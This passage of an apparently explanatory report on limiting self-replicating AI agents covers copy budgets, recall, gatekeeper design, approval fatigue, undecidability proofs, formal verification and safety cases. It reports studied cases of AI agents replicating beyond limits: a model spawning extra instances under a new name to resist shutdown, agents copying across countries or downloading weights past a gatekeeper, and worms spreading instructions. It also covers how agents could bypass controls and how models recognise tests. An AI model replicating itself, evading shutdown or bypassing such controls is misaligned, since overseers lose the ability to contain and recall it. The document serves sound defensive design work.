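*Law at the Speed of AI* has a fuller list of what a copying policy should contain. It includes most of the conditions in the table, along with the models each copy may run on, the most money a copy may spend and any step that needs further approval. It also bars an agent from approving requests from copies it created, because the group of agents that the approval is meant to check would then be approving its own requests.

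A list of permitted hosts is weak if it identifies them by name. In Palisade's chain through four countries, the same name led to a different machine at each step, so a rule permitting only that name would have permitted all three copies. The list also has to be closed, because "every machine on the company network" includes a visitor's laptop as soon as it connects.

The copy budget has to count everything the agent starts, under any name. In one run of the shutdown test by Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet successfully created a replacement group of three instances of its service. After detecting that the original group was still shrinking, it created three more under a different name. A limit of three instances per group would have allowed both steps. More copies also did not mean more success. A preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three instances in 80% of runs and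 completed the task in 20%.

A generation limit alone does not cap the number of copies, because the original could make 10,000 direct copies, all in the first generation. It limits how far the program gets from what people tested and can see. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that whoever gives the first instruction may be unable to monitor agents further down the chain, and may have to rely on each agent's signed reports about the next. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives a version of the limit that software can check. Each grant of authority has a depth number, a new grant must have a lower number than its parent's, and an agent at zero cannot pass on any authority. Only the operator's key should be able to start a chain at four, because otherwise a copy could start a new chain.

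The original and all its copies should share one fixed expiry time. If each copy instead had 24 hours from its own start, the original and four generations of copies could last five days, and without a generation limit the copying could continue indefinitely. Like Stuxnet's expiry date, this limit needs a clock that the host cannot easily set back.

The effects of a copy's actions can outlast the copy. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, had a commercial coding agent list its 143 tools and sort them into ten kinds of effect. Six kinds left things behind, such as scheduled tasks, messages and other agents, that survived a complete reset of the agent. Removing the tools that reached the network eliminated none of those six kinds. A limit on a copy's lifetime therefore has to cover whatever the copy has scheduled or started, as well as the copy itself.

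The same inventory shows why the list of permitted actions must be short. For each of ten effects, Takashita removed every tool that named that effect, except the command line. Five of the effects were still possible because a command line can run almost anything. The counts are rough, since they come from one session of one product and the agent did the sorting itself. But a repair agent with unrestricted use of a command line has no real limit on its actions.

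### Inheritance and recall

Most designs for delegation let a new agent have narrower limits than its parent but never wider ones. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings at the start, including depth and computing cost, which the agent cannot negotiate and can only fall along the chain. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon in which no agent can grant itself authority. If an agent asks to start another with more authority than its own, the harness refuses the whole request instead of reducing the authority requested.

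For copying, an unaltered permit is better than a narrower one because it is easier to inspect. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) notes that comparing two permissions depends on what they mean. Permission to read one customer's case is narrower than permission to read all support records, but somebody has to define how software should recognise this. If the permit never changes, an inspector only has to check that the file's short digital fingerprint matches that of the signed original.

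Copies with the same permit can still behave differently, because notes from earlier copies can change what later ones do, as in Anthropic's household-device tests. The inheritance condition should therefore also require copies to keep the same harness, weights and standing instructions, and let them pass on only restricted notes, such as a list of machines already repaired.

Recall can fail even when the stop order works on the agent that receives it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where someone terminates a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running unseen. Eisenach and colleagues' harness avoids this by retiring all of an agent's descendants along with it, starting with the most distant. This requires a record of which agent started which, and the ability to reach every descendant.

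A lease stops copies that nobody can reach, because each copy stops after 15 minutes unless it contacts the operator to renew its permission. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends such short grants for risky powers, and a stated limit on how long a withdrawal of permission may take to arrive. A lease suits the company in the example, but an army whose program has to work without communications could not use one. Its only dependable way to recall the program would be the expiry date.

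Systems designed for ordinary office agents can also be too lenient for software that copies itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that revokes individual delegations but lets a shared agent keep its access while another independent chain of permission remains valid. This makes sense for an agent that serves two departments, but under the same rule a copy with two permits could keep running after either one was recalled. A stop order should therefore apply to the copy itself, however many permits it has.

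### A property that holds at every moment

Three of the conditions combine into a single property: at every moment, every running copy is on a permitted host, is within its lifetime, and carries the original limits.

Let *R*(*t*) be the set of copies running at time *t*, *H*(*t*) the permitted hosts at that time, *T* the time the permit ends, and *L* the limits in the signed permit. For every *t* and every copy *c* in *R*(*t*), host(*c*) must be in *H*(*t*), *t* must be earlier than *T*, and limits(*c*) must equal *L*. The limits never change. A copy's counters, such as the number of generations it has left, are separate from *L* and can only go down.

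An inspector who finds a copy can check all of this on that one machine by comparing the machine's key with the list, the current time with the permit's expiry time, and the copy's permit with the original. The inspector does not need to find the other copies first. But finding compliant copies, however many, does not show that undiscovered copies also comply.

To establish that the property always holds, an engineer would show that it is true at launch and that no later event can make it false. Besides copying, the events to examine include the passage of time and the removal of a host from the list while a copy is running on it. A check made only at the moment of copying would miss both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking an agent's authority again at every privileged action, especially after delays and retries. An idle copy takes no actions, so it also needs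 a timer to trigger the check.

The property covers only running copies, so a copy stored in a backup does not violate it. If somebody later restores that backup, the copy may start on a machine that is no longer on the list. Each copy should therefore check its permit whenever it starts, before doing anything else.

A small separate program, the gatekeeper, should perform these checks rather than the AI model itself. Every copying request must pass through the gatekeeper, which can refuse it. *Bounded Agents* similarly has the surrounding infrastructure track the limits, and the agent cannot influence them.

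### Why 121 copies is the maximum

The property limits where copies run and for how long, but not how many there are. The example limits their number by giving each copy a number of generations left and a number of copies it may still make. The original starts with four generations and three copies.

An agent can copy itself only if it has at least one copy and one generation left. The gatekeeper first subtracts one from the number of copies the agent may still make. It then allows the new copy to make three copies of its own and gives it one generation fewer than its parent has.

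Let *N*(*g*) be the size of the largest possible family that starts from an agent with *g* generations left, counting the agent itself. Then *N*(0) = 1, and *N*(*g*) = 1 + 3*N*(*g* − 1), because the agent can make at most three copies, each with *g* − 1 generations left. This gives *N*(1) = 4, *N*(2) = 13, *N*(3) = 40 and *N*(4) = 121. Adding up the generations gives the same total, 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121.

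This argument holds even if no copy has any information about the others. If the network splits in two, copying can continue in both halves and the total still cannot exceed 121. The Xerox worm exceeded its limit in that situation because the limit applied only to running segments, whereas the limit of 121 applies to all copies ever made. The drawback is that nothing replaces a copy that crashes, and the further copies that could have descended from it are lost too.

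The gatekeeper has to subtract one before each copy attempt. If it waited to hear that the new copy was working, a lost confirmation would lead it to try again and make an extra, uncounted copy. Counting attempts avoids this but wastes some of the allowance on failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds four times in five, the expected total is 1 + 2.4 + 2.4² + 2.4³ + 2.4⁴, or about 56 copies. Restoring a backup could also reset a counter to three, so the gatekeeper has to store its counters where a restore won't overwrite them.

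Small increases in the permit's limits greatly increase the number of copies it allows. If each copy can make three more, the total, counting the original, is 121 after four generations and 364 after five. If each can make four more, the total is 341 after four generations. An official who sees a fifth generation as a minor extension would be approving about three times as many copies.

A family of 121 copies can occupy only about 1% of the company's machines. To repair them all, each copy would have to repair about 83 machines over the network without copying itself to them. Putting a copy on every machine would take nine generations, since eight allow only 9,841 copies. Nine allow 29,524, more than the company has machines, so the list of hosts would limit the number of copies instead, provided that each host accepted only one. A company that needs nine generations should probably reconsider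 an ordinary central update.

### Setting an overall budget

Suppose the company wants no more than 50 copies across the whole family. The two counters can guarantee this only by also restricting the shape of the family. If 49 copies exist and two agents in different buildings each try to make another, neither can determine from its own counters that only one more copy is allowed.

A shared counter can enforce a limit on the total number of copies as long as the copies can reach it. The counter has to check the remaining budget and reduce it in a single step, which *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* calls atomic accounting. Otherwise, two agents could both see that one copy is left and both go ahead. An agent that cannot reach the counter has to stop copying, because the total could otherwise exceed the limit.

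The company can also divide the budget in advance. The original counts as one of the 50 and starts with 49 permissions to copy. It uses three to make its first copies and divides the other 46 among them, giving one copy 16 and the other two 15 each. Each copy does the same with its own copies. No copy can use or pass on more permissions than it holds, so the total stays within 50 without any communication between copies. But a copy that crashes immediately leaves up to 16 permissions unused.

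Eisenach and colleagues recover such losses by lending the budget, so that what an agent borrowed returns to its parent when the agent retires. Their mathematical guarantee covers only one batch of loans, and they say later loans and returns need a further argument. Returns are especially risky for copies on other machines, because a parent that mistakes a disconnected copy for one that has shut down would reuse permissions the copy still holds.

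A permission stored as a file is easy to duplicate. Two agents could present the same signed permission to two different hosts, and the signature would be valid on both. The company can prevent this by naming a single host in each permission and having that host accept it only once. As long as the hosts follow this rule, the number of copies cannot exceed the number of permissions, even if an agent cheats. However, somebody has to choose the 50 hosts beforehand, so this method suits a planned repair much better than a search for infected machines.

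### What human approval should require

The Beijing statement on red lines requires explicit human approval, but Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Their recommendations, from a two-day workshop with 20 participants, concern AI that does AI research rather than AI that copies itself. They recommend that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, not merely know the facts, and that developers not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

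This suggests that approval for copying is specific only if the person giving it can say, without asking the agent, where copies can go, what they can do there, how many there can be and how long it would take to stop them all.

Requiring separate approval for every copy is probably the worst arrangement, even though it sounds like the strictest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 hired testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The full family in the example would need 120 approvals, most of them after the 50th request.

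The exact figures are open to doubt because Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, and because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had less at stake than a company's own staff would. But neither reason explains why people did worse as the requests accumulated.

Requiring two people to approve a request, one of the forms of delegation listed in *Overlaying Governance* (2026), would help less than it seems. If each person independently refused 13.6% of dangerous requests, together they would block about 25%. The requirement protects better against one dishonest approver than against inattention by both.

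Takashita shows mathematically why refusing most requests may not stop a population of agents from growing. If each agent makes *b* requests to copy itself and the approver grants each with probability *p*, each agent makes *bp* copies on average. Above an average of one, the population can grow without limit. In simulations with eight requests per agent, the population reached 100,000 in none of the runs when the average was 0.9 and in 21% of them when it was 1.1. An approver who grants one request in ten would contain agents that ask eight times but not agents that ask twelve times, so agents could escape a strict approver's control by making more requests.

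A fixed cap limits the population however many requests are approved. Takashita found in simulation that a cap of 4,096 always kept the population below 100,000, though this follows from arithmetic alone. If each agent may make three copies and copying stops after four generations, the repair agent's family cannot exceed 121, even if the approver grants every request. Human judgement is therefore more useful for choosing the limits than for counting copies.

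That favours approving a whole campaign, meaning one launch of one program for one job. The permit is then a plan that somebody can read in advance. Users of Anthropic's agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed and 3% of its single requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, although many may have rejected them for reasons unrelated to safety.

The gatekeeper can approve each copy within the campaign. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check, which uses an AI model, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but let the rest through. A gatekeeper for copying should not need an AI model, because it only has to look up a key, read a clock and check two counters. Clymer and colleagues' warning about letting AI judge safety evidence does not apply to such a program.

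Some decisions will fall outside the permit, and copies can ask for them faster than a person can answer. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a maximum rate of such requests for the whole group of agents. Above that rate, the system narrows what the agents may do or suspends further copying until the person has caught up. This is a sensible default because a backlog then delays the repair rather than wearing down the person.

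Approving a class of missions, such as "repairs on company networks this year", fails the test above because the approver cannot know the hosts, the program's version or the number of launches. A regulator could still use class approval to set upper limits, such as five generations and 48 hours, and leave a named person to approve each campaign within them.

### Cases that strain the definition

Five cases are awkward for the permit.

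An agent may install a different model on the next machine, as Palisade's Claude agents did with Qwen. If the permit counted only exact copies, an agent could avoid every limit by switching models. *Law at the Speed of AI* uses "replicant" for both a copy and a new agent with another function, and applies the same policy to each. A copying permit should likewise count any AI agent, copy or not, that the program starts on another machine and that can keep running after the program stops. Short-lived helpers could be exempt. Eisenach and colleagues' harness has a category for them, in which the new agent retires automatically when the call that started it returns. The permit should also name the models that may be installed, because putting a more capable one on the next machine changes the risk without changing the number of agents.

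An agent may send only instructions, as AgentWorm did. The host conditions may seem satisfied, because the receiving machine's owner agreed to the model and harness already on it. But the receiving agent follows its own owner's limits rather than the permit's, so if it counts as a copy, it fails the inheritance condition. It should count as a copy when the message changes its standing instructions and leads it to pass the message on. An ordinary request that ends with a reply does neither. Messages are harder to classify when they ask for a lasting change but don't ask the recipient to pass them on, such as "always send me a copy of your weekly report". The rules on permitted actions should cover these.

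An agent that rents a server has the owner's consent through its contract with the hosting company, but it has its operator's permission only if the permit covers rented machines. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that pays for a server for its offspring in Bitcoin and transfers some of its funds to the offspring. The software first checks that it will have enough left to keep itself running. This check does not serve as a copy budget, because the more the software earns, the more copies it can make.

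*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers an AI agent that earns its own income and buys hosting. The population of copies would persist if the agent made them faster than other people took them down. A spending limit can prevent this if it caps total spending regardless of income. With $200 and servers at $10 each, an agent can rent 20. If it then earns $500, a limit based on its balance would let it rent 50 more, while a $200 limit on total spending would still stop it at 20. The company could also permit only servers rented through the company's own account with one provider. An inspector could then count the servers from the provider's records instead of relying on the agent.

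An agent may persuade a person to install it. Because the person has both consented and helped, this copying appears to meet even the Beijing statement's requirement of human "assistance". Such help has never been much of a safeguard, since computer viruses have always needed somebody to run an infected program. Under the permit, it therefore doesn't matter who typed the command. If the agent asked for the copy, the copy counts against the budget and must be on a permitted host. An owner's consent should count only if they knew that the program could copy itself again, and an employee who does not own the machine cannot consent. A chatbot that recommends its publisher's ordinary app would not be affected, because the app does not continue the chatbot's work or copy itself.

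The company may sell a laptop, or return a rented server that the provider then rents to someone else, while a copy is still running on it. The copy is then forbidden, even though it hasn't copied itself to a new machine. If the company removes the machine's key from the list when it hands over the machine, a 15-minute lease limits the violation to 15 minutes. If it forgets, the lease keeps renewing, so the permit should require the company to remove the copy before the handover.

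The sale of the whole company is harder to handle, because all 10,000 machines change hands at once and the new owner may want the repair to continue. The permit could give the new owner a short period to sign again and require every copy to stop if they don't. During that period, the new owner needs a way to stop the copies without the seller's help, because the seller may no longer have any staff.

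## Verifying before release that the limits hold

The company's permit limits the repair agent to 121 copies, but the permit alone does not ensure that the software stays within that limit. Before release, somebody has to establish that no copy will run without its limits. Some methods of doing this remain possible even though Fred Cohen proved in 1984 that no program can reliably tell which other programs are viruses. AI has recently made one of these methods much less laborious.

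### Cohen's proof and Rice's theorem

Cohen counted a program as a virus if it modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof in Cohen (1984), *Cure of Computer Viruses*, works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker, D, exists. Given the text of any program, D always finishes and correctly answers whether the program is a virus.
2. Somebody writes a program, CV, that contains D. When CV starts, it runs D on CV's own text.
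3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. CV is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. CV is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.
5. Either answer is wrong, so D cannot exist.

CV can examine its own text because a running program can read its own code from the computer's memory, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. This ability also rules out a perfect checker of permits. An agent could run the checker on itself, then exceed its copy budget if the checker certified it and stay within the budget if not, making the checker wrong in both cases.

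Henry Gordon Rice had published a broader theorem in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can give the right answer about every program.

Rice's theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. For any program Q, an engineer can write a second program that simulates Q and then, if Q finishes, requests 122 copies of itself. The second program exceeds the budget exactly when Q finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether a program exceeds the budget would also solve the halting problem.

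Cohen's result is closely related to Rice's theorem but does not follow directly from it. Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour, but whether a program copies itself also depends on its text. For example, if two different programs both output the text of the first, they behave identically, but only the first has copied itself.

Cohen also proved that no checker can always tell whether two altered versions of a virus are equivalent. This would be a serious problem for a permit that let copies rewrite themselves. The example permit avoids it by requiring every copy to keep the same weights, harness and standing instructions, so a checker only has to confirm that the files are identical, which is easy.

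*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that a single procedure can eventually confirm every violation of a requirement such as "never open the safe", but no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. With a fixed limit on computation, it is always possible in principle to determine whether a program complies, but no checker that is always correct can also be fast. The repair agent's copies all stop at 6 a.m. on Sunday, so their compliance could in principle be checked, but checking every possibility would take far longer than the weekend.

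### What the proofs leave open

The theorems rule out a checker that is right about every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from deciding whether a particular program has a property. For example, a short proof can show that a program that prints the date and stops never copies itself. Cohen likewise noted that for any particular virus, there is a detection scheme that can catch it.

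A regulator can avoid the problem by letting the checker return "not shown" and refusing permission in those cases. This checker would never approve a program that breaks its limits, but it would also reject some that would have stayed within them. That burden would fall on the applicant, who could rewrite the program until its compliance was easy to prove.

Melo and colleagues recommend that engineers start with a few components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Their simplest example is an image classifier whose output should be a probability but sometimes falls below zero or above one. A final step that limits values to that range guarantees a valid output, even if nobody understands how the classifier works. A similar filter could replace any forbidden output of an AI model with a harmless one.

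The filter can check the model's output only if the model finishes producing it. Agents run their models in loops that may never end, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the loop to stop after a set number of steps. The permit's generation limit and expiry time are similarly meant to keep copying from continuing indefinitely.

### Proof about the AI model itself

Ideally, the company would prove that the AI model never tries to escape its limits. This is possible in theory because a model computes each output in a fixed number of steps, so somebody could test every possible input. But an input of *L* bits has 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible values, and Melo and colleagues give 2<sup>80</sup> as an example of a tractable number. Ten characters of text, at eight bits each, already have that many possible values. A repair agent reads error messages and file listings thousands of characters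 long, so testing every input is impractical.

Researchers can sometimes verify a system without checking inputs one at a time. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes neural certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies that a system has the desired property. They are promising for networks that control physical equipment such as a power grid, because a controller typically has a short list of numerical inputs and engineers can write its goal as an equation. The model in a repair agent, however, has billions of parameters and reads whatever text it finds.

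A proof also needs a precise definition of copying, and the model only produces text. The same command to copy a folder to another machine might create a backup or a new agent, depending on what the folder contains and what the other machine does with it. A definition based only on the model's output would have to tell these cases apart without information about either machine.

The proof would also have to cover hostile inputs. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* points out that people find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by searching intensively. An attacker may therefore use an input that would almost never occur by chance.

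If the system can change itself, a proof that the limits hold may no longer apply after the change. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that it may be possible to verify a fixed system at one moment. But no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. This supports the permit's rule that copies keep the same weights and harness.

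Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only a general AI could audit another general AI, so the supervisor would be just as impossible to verify. This would be a strong objection if the supervisor had to judge the agent's reasoning, but the gatekeeper makes only a few simple checks.

### Proof about the gatekeeper

In 1972 the computer security researcher James Anderson set out three requirements for a program that controls access. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), every relevant request must pass through the program, nothing it governs may be able to alter it, and it must be small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

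A proof that the repair agent stays within its copy budget could track one number through every event. This number is the total copies made so far, including the original, plus the maximum number of further copies that the existing ones could lead to. At launch it is 1 + 120 = 121.

When the original makes its first copy, there are two agents. The original may make two more copies, each of which could start a family of 40, adding up to 80 agents. The new copy may make three, each of which could start a family of 13, adding up to 39. The total is 2 + 80 + 39, which is still 121. Every successful copy or refused request leaves this total unchanged, and a failed attempt or a crash can only lower it, so there can never be more than 121 agents.

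*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses this kind of argument, called induction, for a gatekeeper that checks an AI agent's actions. The system starts in a safe state, and the gatekeeper either blocks an action, which leaves the state unchanged, or finds that it complies with the rules. The proof assumes that every action goes through the gatekeeper and that the action carried out is the one it checked, with no other effects.

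For copying across a network, engineers must also assume that the agent has no way around the gatekeeper. If it can connect to another machine directly, or get that machine to download the weights from a public website, as some of Palisade's agents did, no request reaches the gatekeeper. Engineers can confine the agent so that its only outside connection leads to the gatekeeper, but then they have to verify the confinement too.

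*Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a way to detect some bypasses afterwards by checking that every recorded action matches an earlier, signed permission from the gatekeeper. This works only if the record is complete, and an action that bypassed the gatekeeper may also be missing from the record.

The signing keys must also stay secret. Anyone who gets the head of IT's key can sign a permit for 10,000 copies, and even a gatekeeper that works perfectly will accept it.

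Finally, each host must run the gatekeeper unaltered and give it the correct time. Whoever fully controls a machine can replace the gatekeeper on it. This is a particular problem for a repair agent, because a hostile program may already control some of the machines it has to repair. The company could copy the agent only to clean machines and have it repair infected ones over the network, which is how it has to repair most machines anyway.

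### The falling cost of proof

Engineers have verified programs much more complicated than this gatekeeper. The best-known is seL4, the core of an operating system. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that the proof covers its entire implementation in the programming language C and rules out crashes. Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Amazon's Cedar is closer to a gatekeeper because it decides whether to grant requests for access. It uses a formally verified method, according to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026).

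Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the program. The proof was more than 20 times the length of the program.

AI has quickly changed how software is proved correct. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general coding agent, given a whole statement to prove, did better than systems built for such proofs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and then proved the new version correct for every possible input. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, said that nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

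ImperialViolet describes a smaller test, on a table-building function in a program that unpacks compressed files. Several models proved four general properties of the function in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change some of the code to make the proof easier. ImperialViolet warns that the effort may grow too quickly in larger systems, but this matters less for a gatekeeper, which can be small.

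A small, conventional program can check every step of a proof, so the company does not have to trust the AI that wrote it, but it does have to trust the statement being proved. *LARK* (2026), a system for verifying AI-written programs for graphics processors, fixes that statement before the AI writes anything. A mistake by the AI can then make the proof fail but cannot produce a certificate for the wrong statement. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), AI agents write the program, its formal specification and the proof from a request in ordinary language. This is convenient, but a permit needs the statement fixed in advance, as in LARK, because an agent that misread "121 copies in all" as "121 copies per machine" could write a valid proof that the program obeys the wrong limit.

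A proof can miss faults outside the code it covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a later test of the zlib conversion, in which a Claude agent looked for faults in the program. Over about 19 hours and more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one fault in the software that every Lean program needs in order to run and another in an unverified part of the compression program. A verified gatekeeper would also depend on other software, including the operating system and the code that checks signatures. Some of that software is improving. Lean (2026) reports that engineers are verifying SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, as its programmers rewrite it.

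### Copies that carry their own proof

A company could also require every copy to come with a proof. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. The supplier attaches a proof that the program follows the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient does not have to trust the supplier. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered version still follows the rules.

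For the repair agent, each host would refuse any copy whose harness lacked a valid proof that all its copying requests go through the gatekeeper. This would be especially useful between organisations that do not fully trust one another, such as armies whose vehicles share a network in a NATO operation. The proof would cover the harness but not the model's weights, so the harness would have to confine the model whatever text the model produced. Proofs would also protect only hosts that check them, and not, for example, a stranger's television that accepts any program.

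The same approach can apply to individual requests. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) cites a 2001 system for proof-carrying authorisation, in which each requester supplies a proof that it is entitled to make the request. A copy could use such a proof to show a new host that its permission traces back to the head of IT's signature.

### The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach from programs to AI systems that act in the world, under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Their proposal combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can audit.

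For the repair agent, the world model would describe the machines, the connections between them and the ways to start a program on each, and the permit would serve as the specification. The proof would be only as reliable as the world model. If the engineers left out the USB drives that people carry between buildings, the proof would still be valid, but a copy could leave on a drive, as copies of Stuxnet did.

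The British research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme was originally meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved so fast that it was no longer worth training specialised ones for the task. ARIA has since moved £18 million from that work to tools for formal verification. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

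Proof methods have advanced faster than political support for requiring them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which connections may enter or leave a network. It would help with the hardest assumption behind a gatekeeper that controls copying, which is that the agent has no other way out.

Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, people will have to focus on auditing specifications and assumptions. An inspector of the repair agent would probably spend little time on the proof and a lot of time checking whether the list of connections was complete.

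### Testing and a safety case

Nobody can prove from the gatekeeper's code that the list of connections is complete or that the keys are safe. For these assumptions, the company has to rely on tests, inspections and judgement, and combine them with the proof in a safety case. The argument for the repair agent might include these claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
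| The gatekeeper applies the permit correctly | A machine-checked proof | The statement proved differs from the permit |
| No copy can start without the gatekeeper | Verified confinement and attempts by outside testers to get around it | There is a route that nobody tried |
| The agent keeps to its permitted actions | Trials on a copy of the company's network | The agent behaves differently after release |
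| Every copy stops within 15 minutes of a stop order | Drills on the real network | The network is overloaded in an emergency |

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) criticise AI companies for using the term "safety case" too loosely. Traditionally, a safety case shows that a system meets a threshold set by a separate decision about acceptable risk. They argue that AI companies have used safety cases to set their own targets, or to support vague claims such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". The repair agent has one job on one network and a listed set of machines, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use or setting for a safety case to address.

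The threshold might be a maximum chance that any copy loses its limits. A single loss would be enough to cause serious trouble, because nothing would limit that copy's descendants. If each of the 120 copying events independently loses the limits with probability *p*, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>120</sup>. If *p* is one in 1,000, that chance is about 11%.

To keep the chance for the whole family at one in 10,000, *p* has to be about 0.0001/120, or roughly 8 in 10 million. The company could try to demonstrate this by running *n* trials without a failure. For 95% confidence, the chance of *n* straight successes must be at most 5% if the true failure rate is *p*, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> must be at most 0.05. This gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, or about 3.6 million trials.

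| Chance of a loss per copying event | Chance of at least one loss in 120 events | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.12% | About 300,000 |
| 8 in 10 million | 0.01% | About 3.6 million |

If one trial failed, the company would need about 5.7 million trials in total, with no second failure, to reach the same confidence. If it fixed the fault, it could not count the earlier results, because they came from a different program.

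Running 3.6 million trials of the complete agent would be slow. Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes per copy. At that speed, the trials would take nearly 370 years on one test network, or about two weeks on 10,000 networks running at once. Testing only the gatekeeper would be far quicker. The kirancodes.me experiment averaged about 1,500 runs a second, which would complete 3.6 million in about 40 minutes. But testing only the gatekeeper would not show whether the agent could get around it.

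### Why the trial count can mislead

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but all copies have the same weights and harness, so they share the same faults. Suppose a fault appears only on machines with a full disk. Three million trials on machines with free space would never reveal it, and every copy that later reached a full disk might lose its limits. The trials would provide little more evidence than a few thousand would, because they would keep testing the same conditions.

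Shared faults can make a loss of control less likely but larger. If one campaign in 1,000 has a fault that affects all 120 copying events, and the other campaigns have none, the chance of a loss in any given campaign is 0.1%. If faults occurred independently at the same average rate per event, the chance would be 11%. However, the campaign with the shared fault would lose control of every new copy at once. A regulator therefore has to ask how many copies could fail together as well as how often one fails.

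Later copies may also differ from the ones in the trials because earlier copies leave them notes. Trials that always start with a fresh agent would miss this, so testers should run whole families through all four generations. Each family would take longer to test, and it would not provide 120 independent trials because its members would share notes and ancestors.

The trials must also resemble conditions on the network after release, including any attackers. An input that makes the agent exceed its limits might occur by chance only once in ten million runs, but an attacker who finds it can leave it on every machine the agent is likely to repair. Recent models can also often tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a trial may not continue after release.

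Random trials are better at finding ordinary faults than at ruling out deliberate attacks. Outside testers who try to make the agent escape provide more useful evidence about attacks, but nobody can convert a month of failed attempts into a reliable escape rate per copying event, because the result depends on how skilled the testers were and what they tried.

### Whether to wait for proof

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes withholding permission until developers have proof, as Russell does. The article argues that statistical limits on errors are not enough because people deliberately search for ways around safeguards. If developers cannot make a rigorous case with current AI models, it says they should design different systems.

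The best argument for waiting is that nobody may be able to recall a copy that has lost its limits, whereas an aircraft maker can ground a fleet after a crash. If a dependable design is a few years away, waiting means losing those years of benefit, but releasing the software early could do irreversible harm.

The alternative is graded evidence, in which regulators demand stronger assurance where a failure would do more harm. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the routine risks of daily life, and a much lower target for design. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable, and engineers should only estimate the risk.

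Engineers often express such requirements as Safety Integrity Levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. The strictest, level 4, allows failure on 0.001% to 0.01% of occasions. The one-in-10,000 target for the repair agent's whole family is at the lenient end of that range. But because there are 120 copying events, each must be about 12 times as reliable as the stricter end requires. A regulator who applied level 4 to each copying event separately could approve a family with a 1.2% chance of losing control.

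Both sides appeal to nuclear regulation, which is a graded standard, so they differ less than they seem to. Even the World Economic Forum contributors, whose ideal is formal proof, recommend built-in safeguards in case the safety case is wrong. The main disagreement is over whether tests of an AI model can show that the probability of failure is very small. For now they probably cannot, because of the problems with shared faults, attackers and models that recognise tests.

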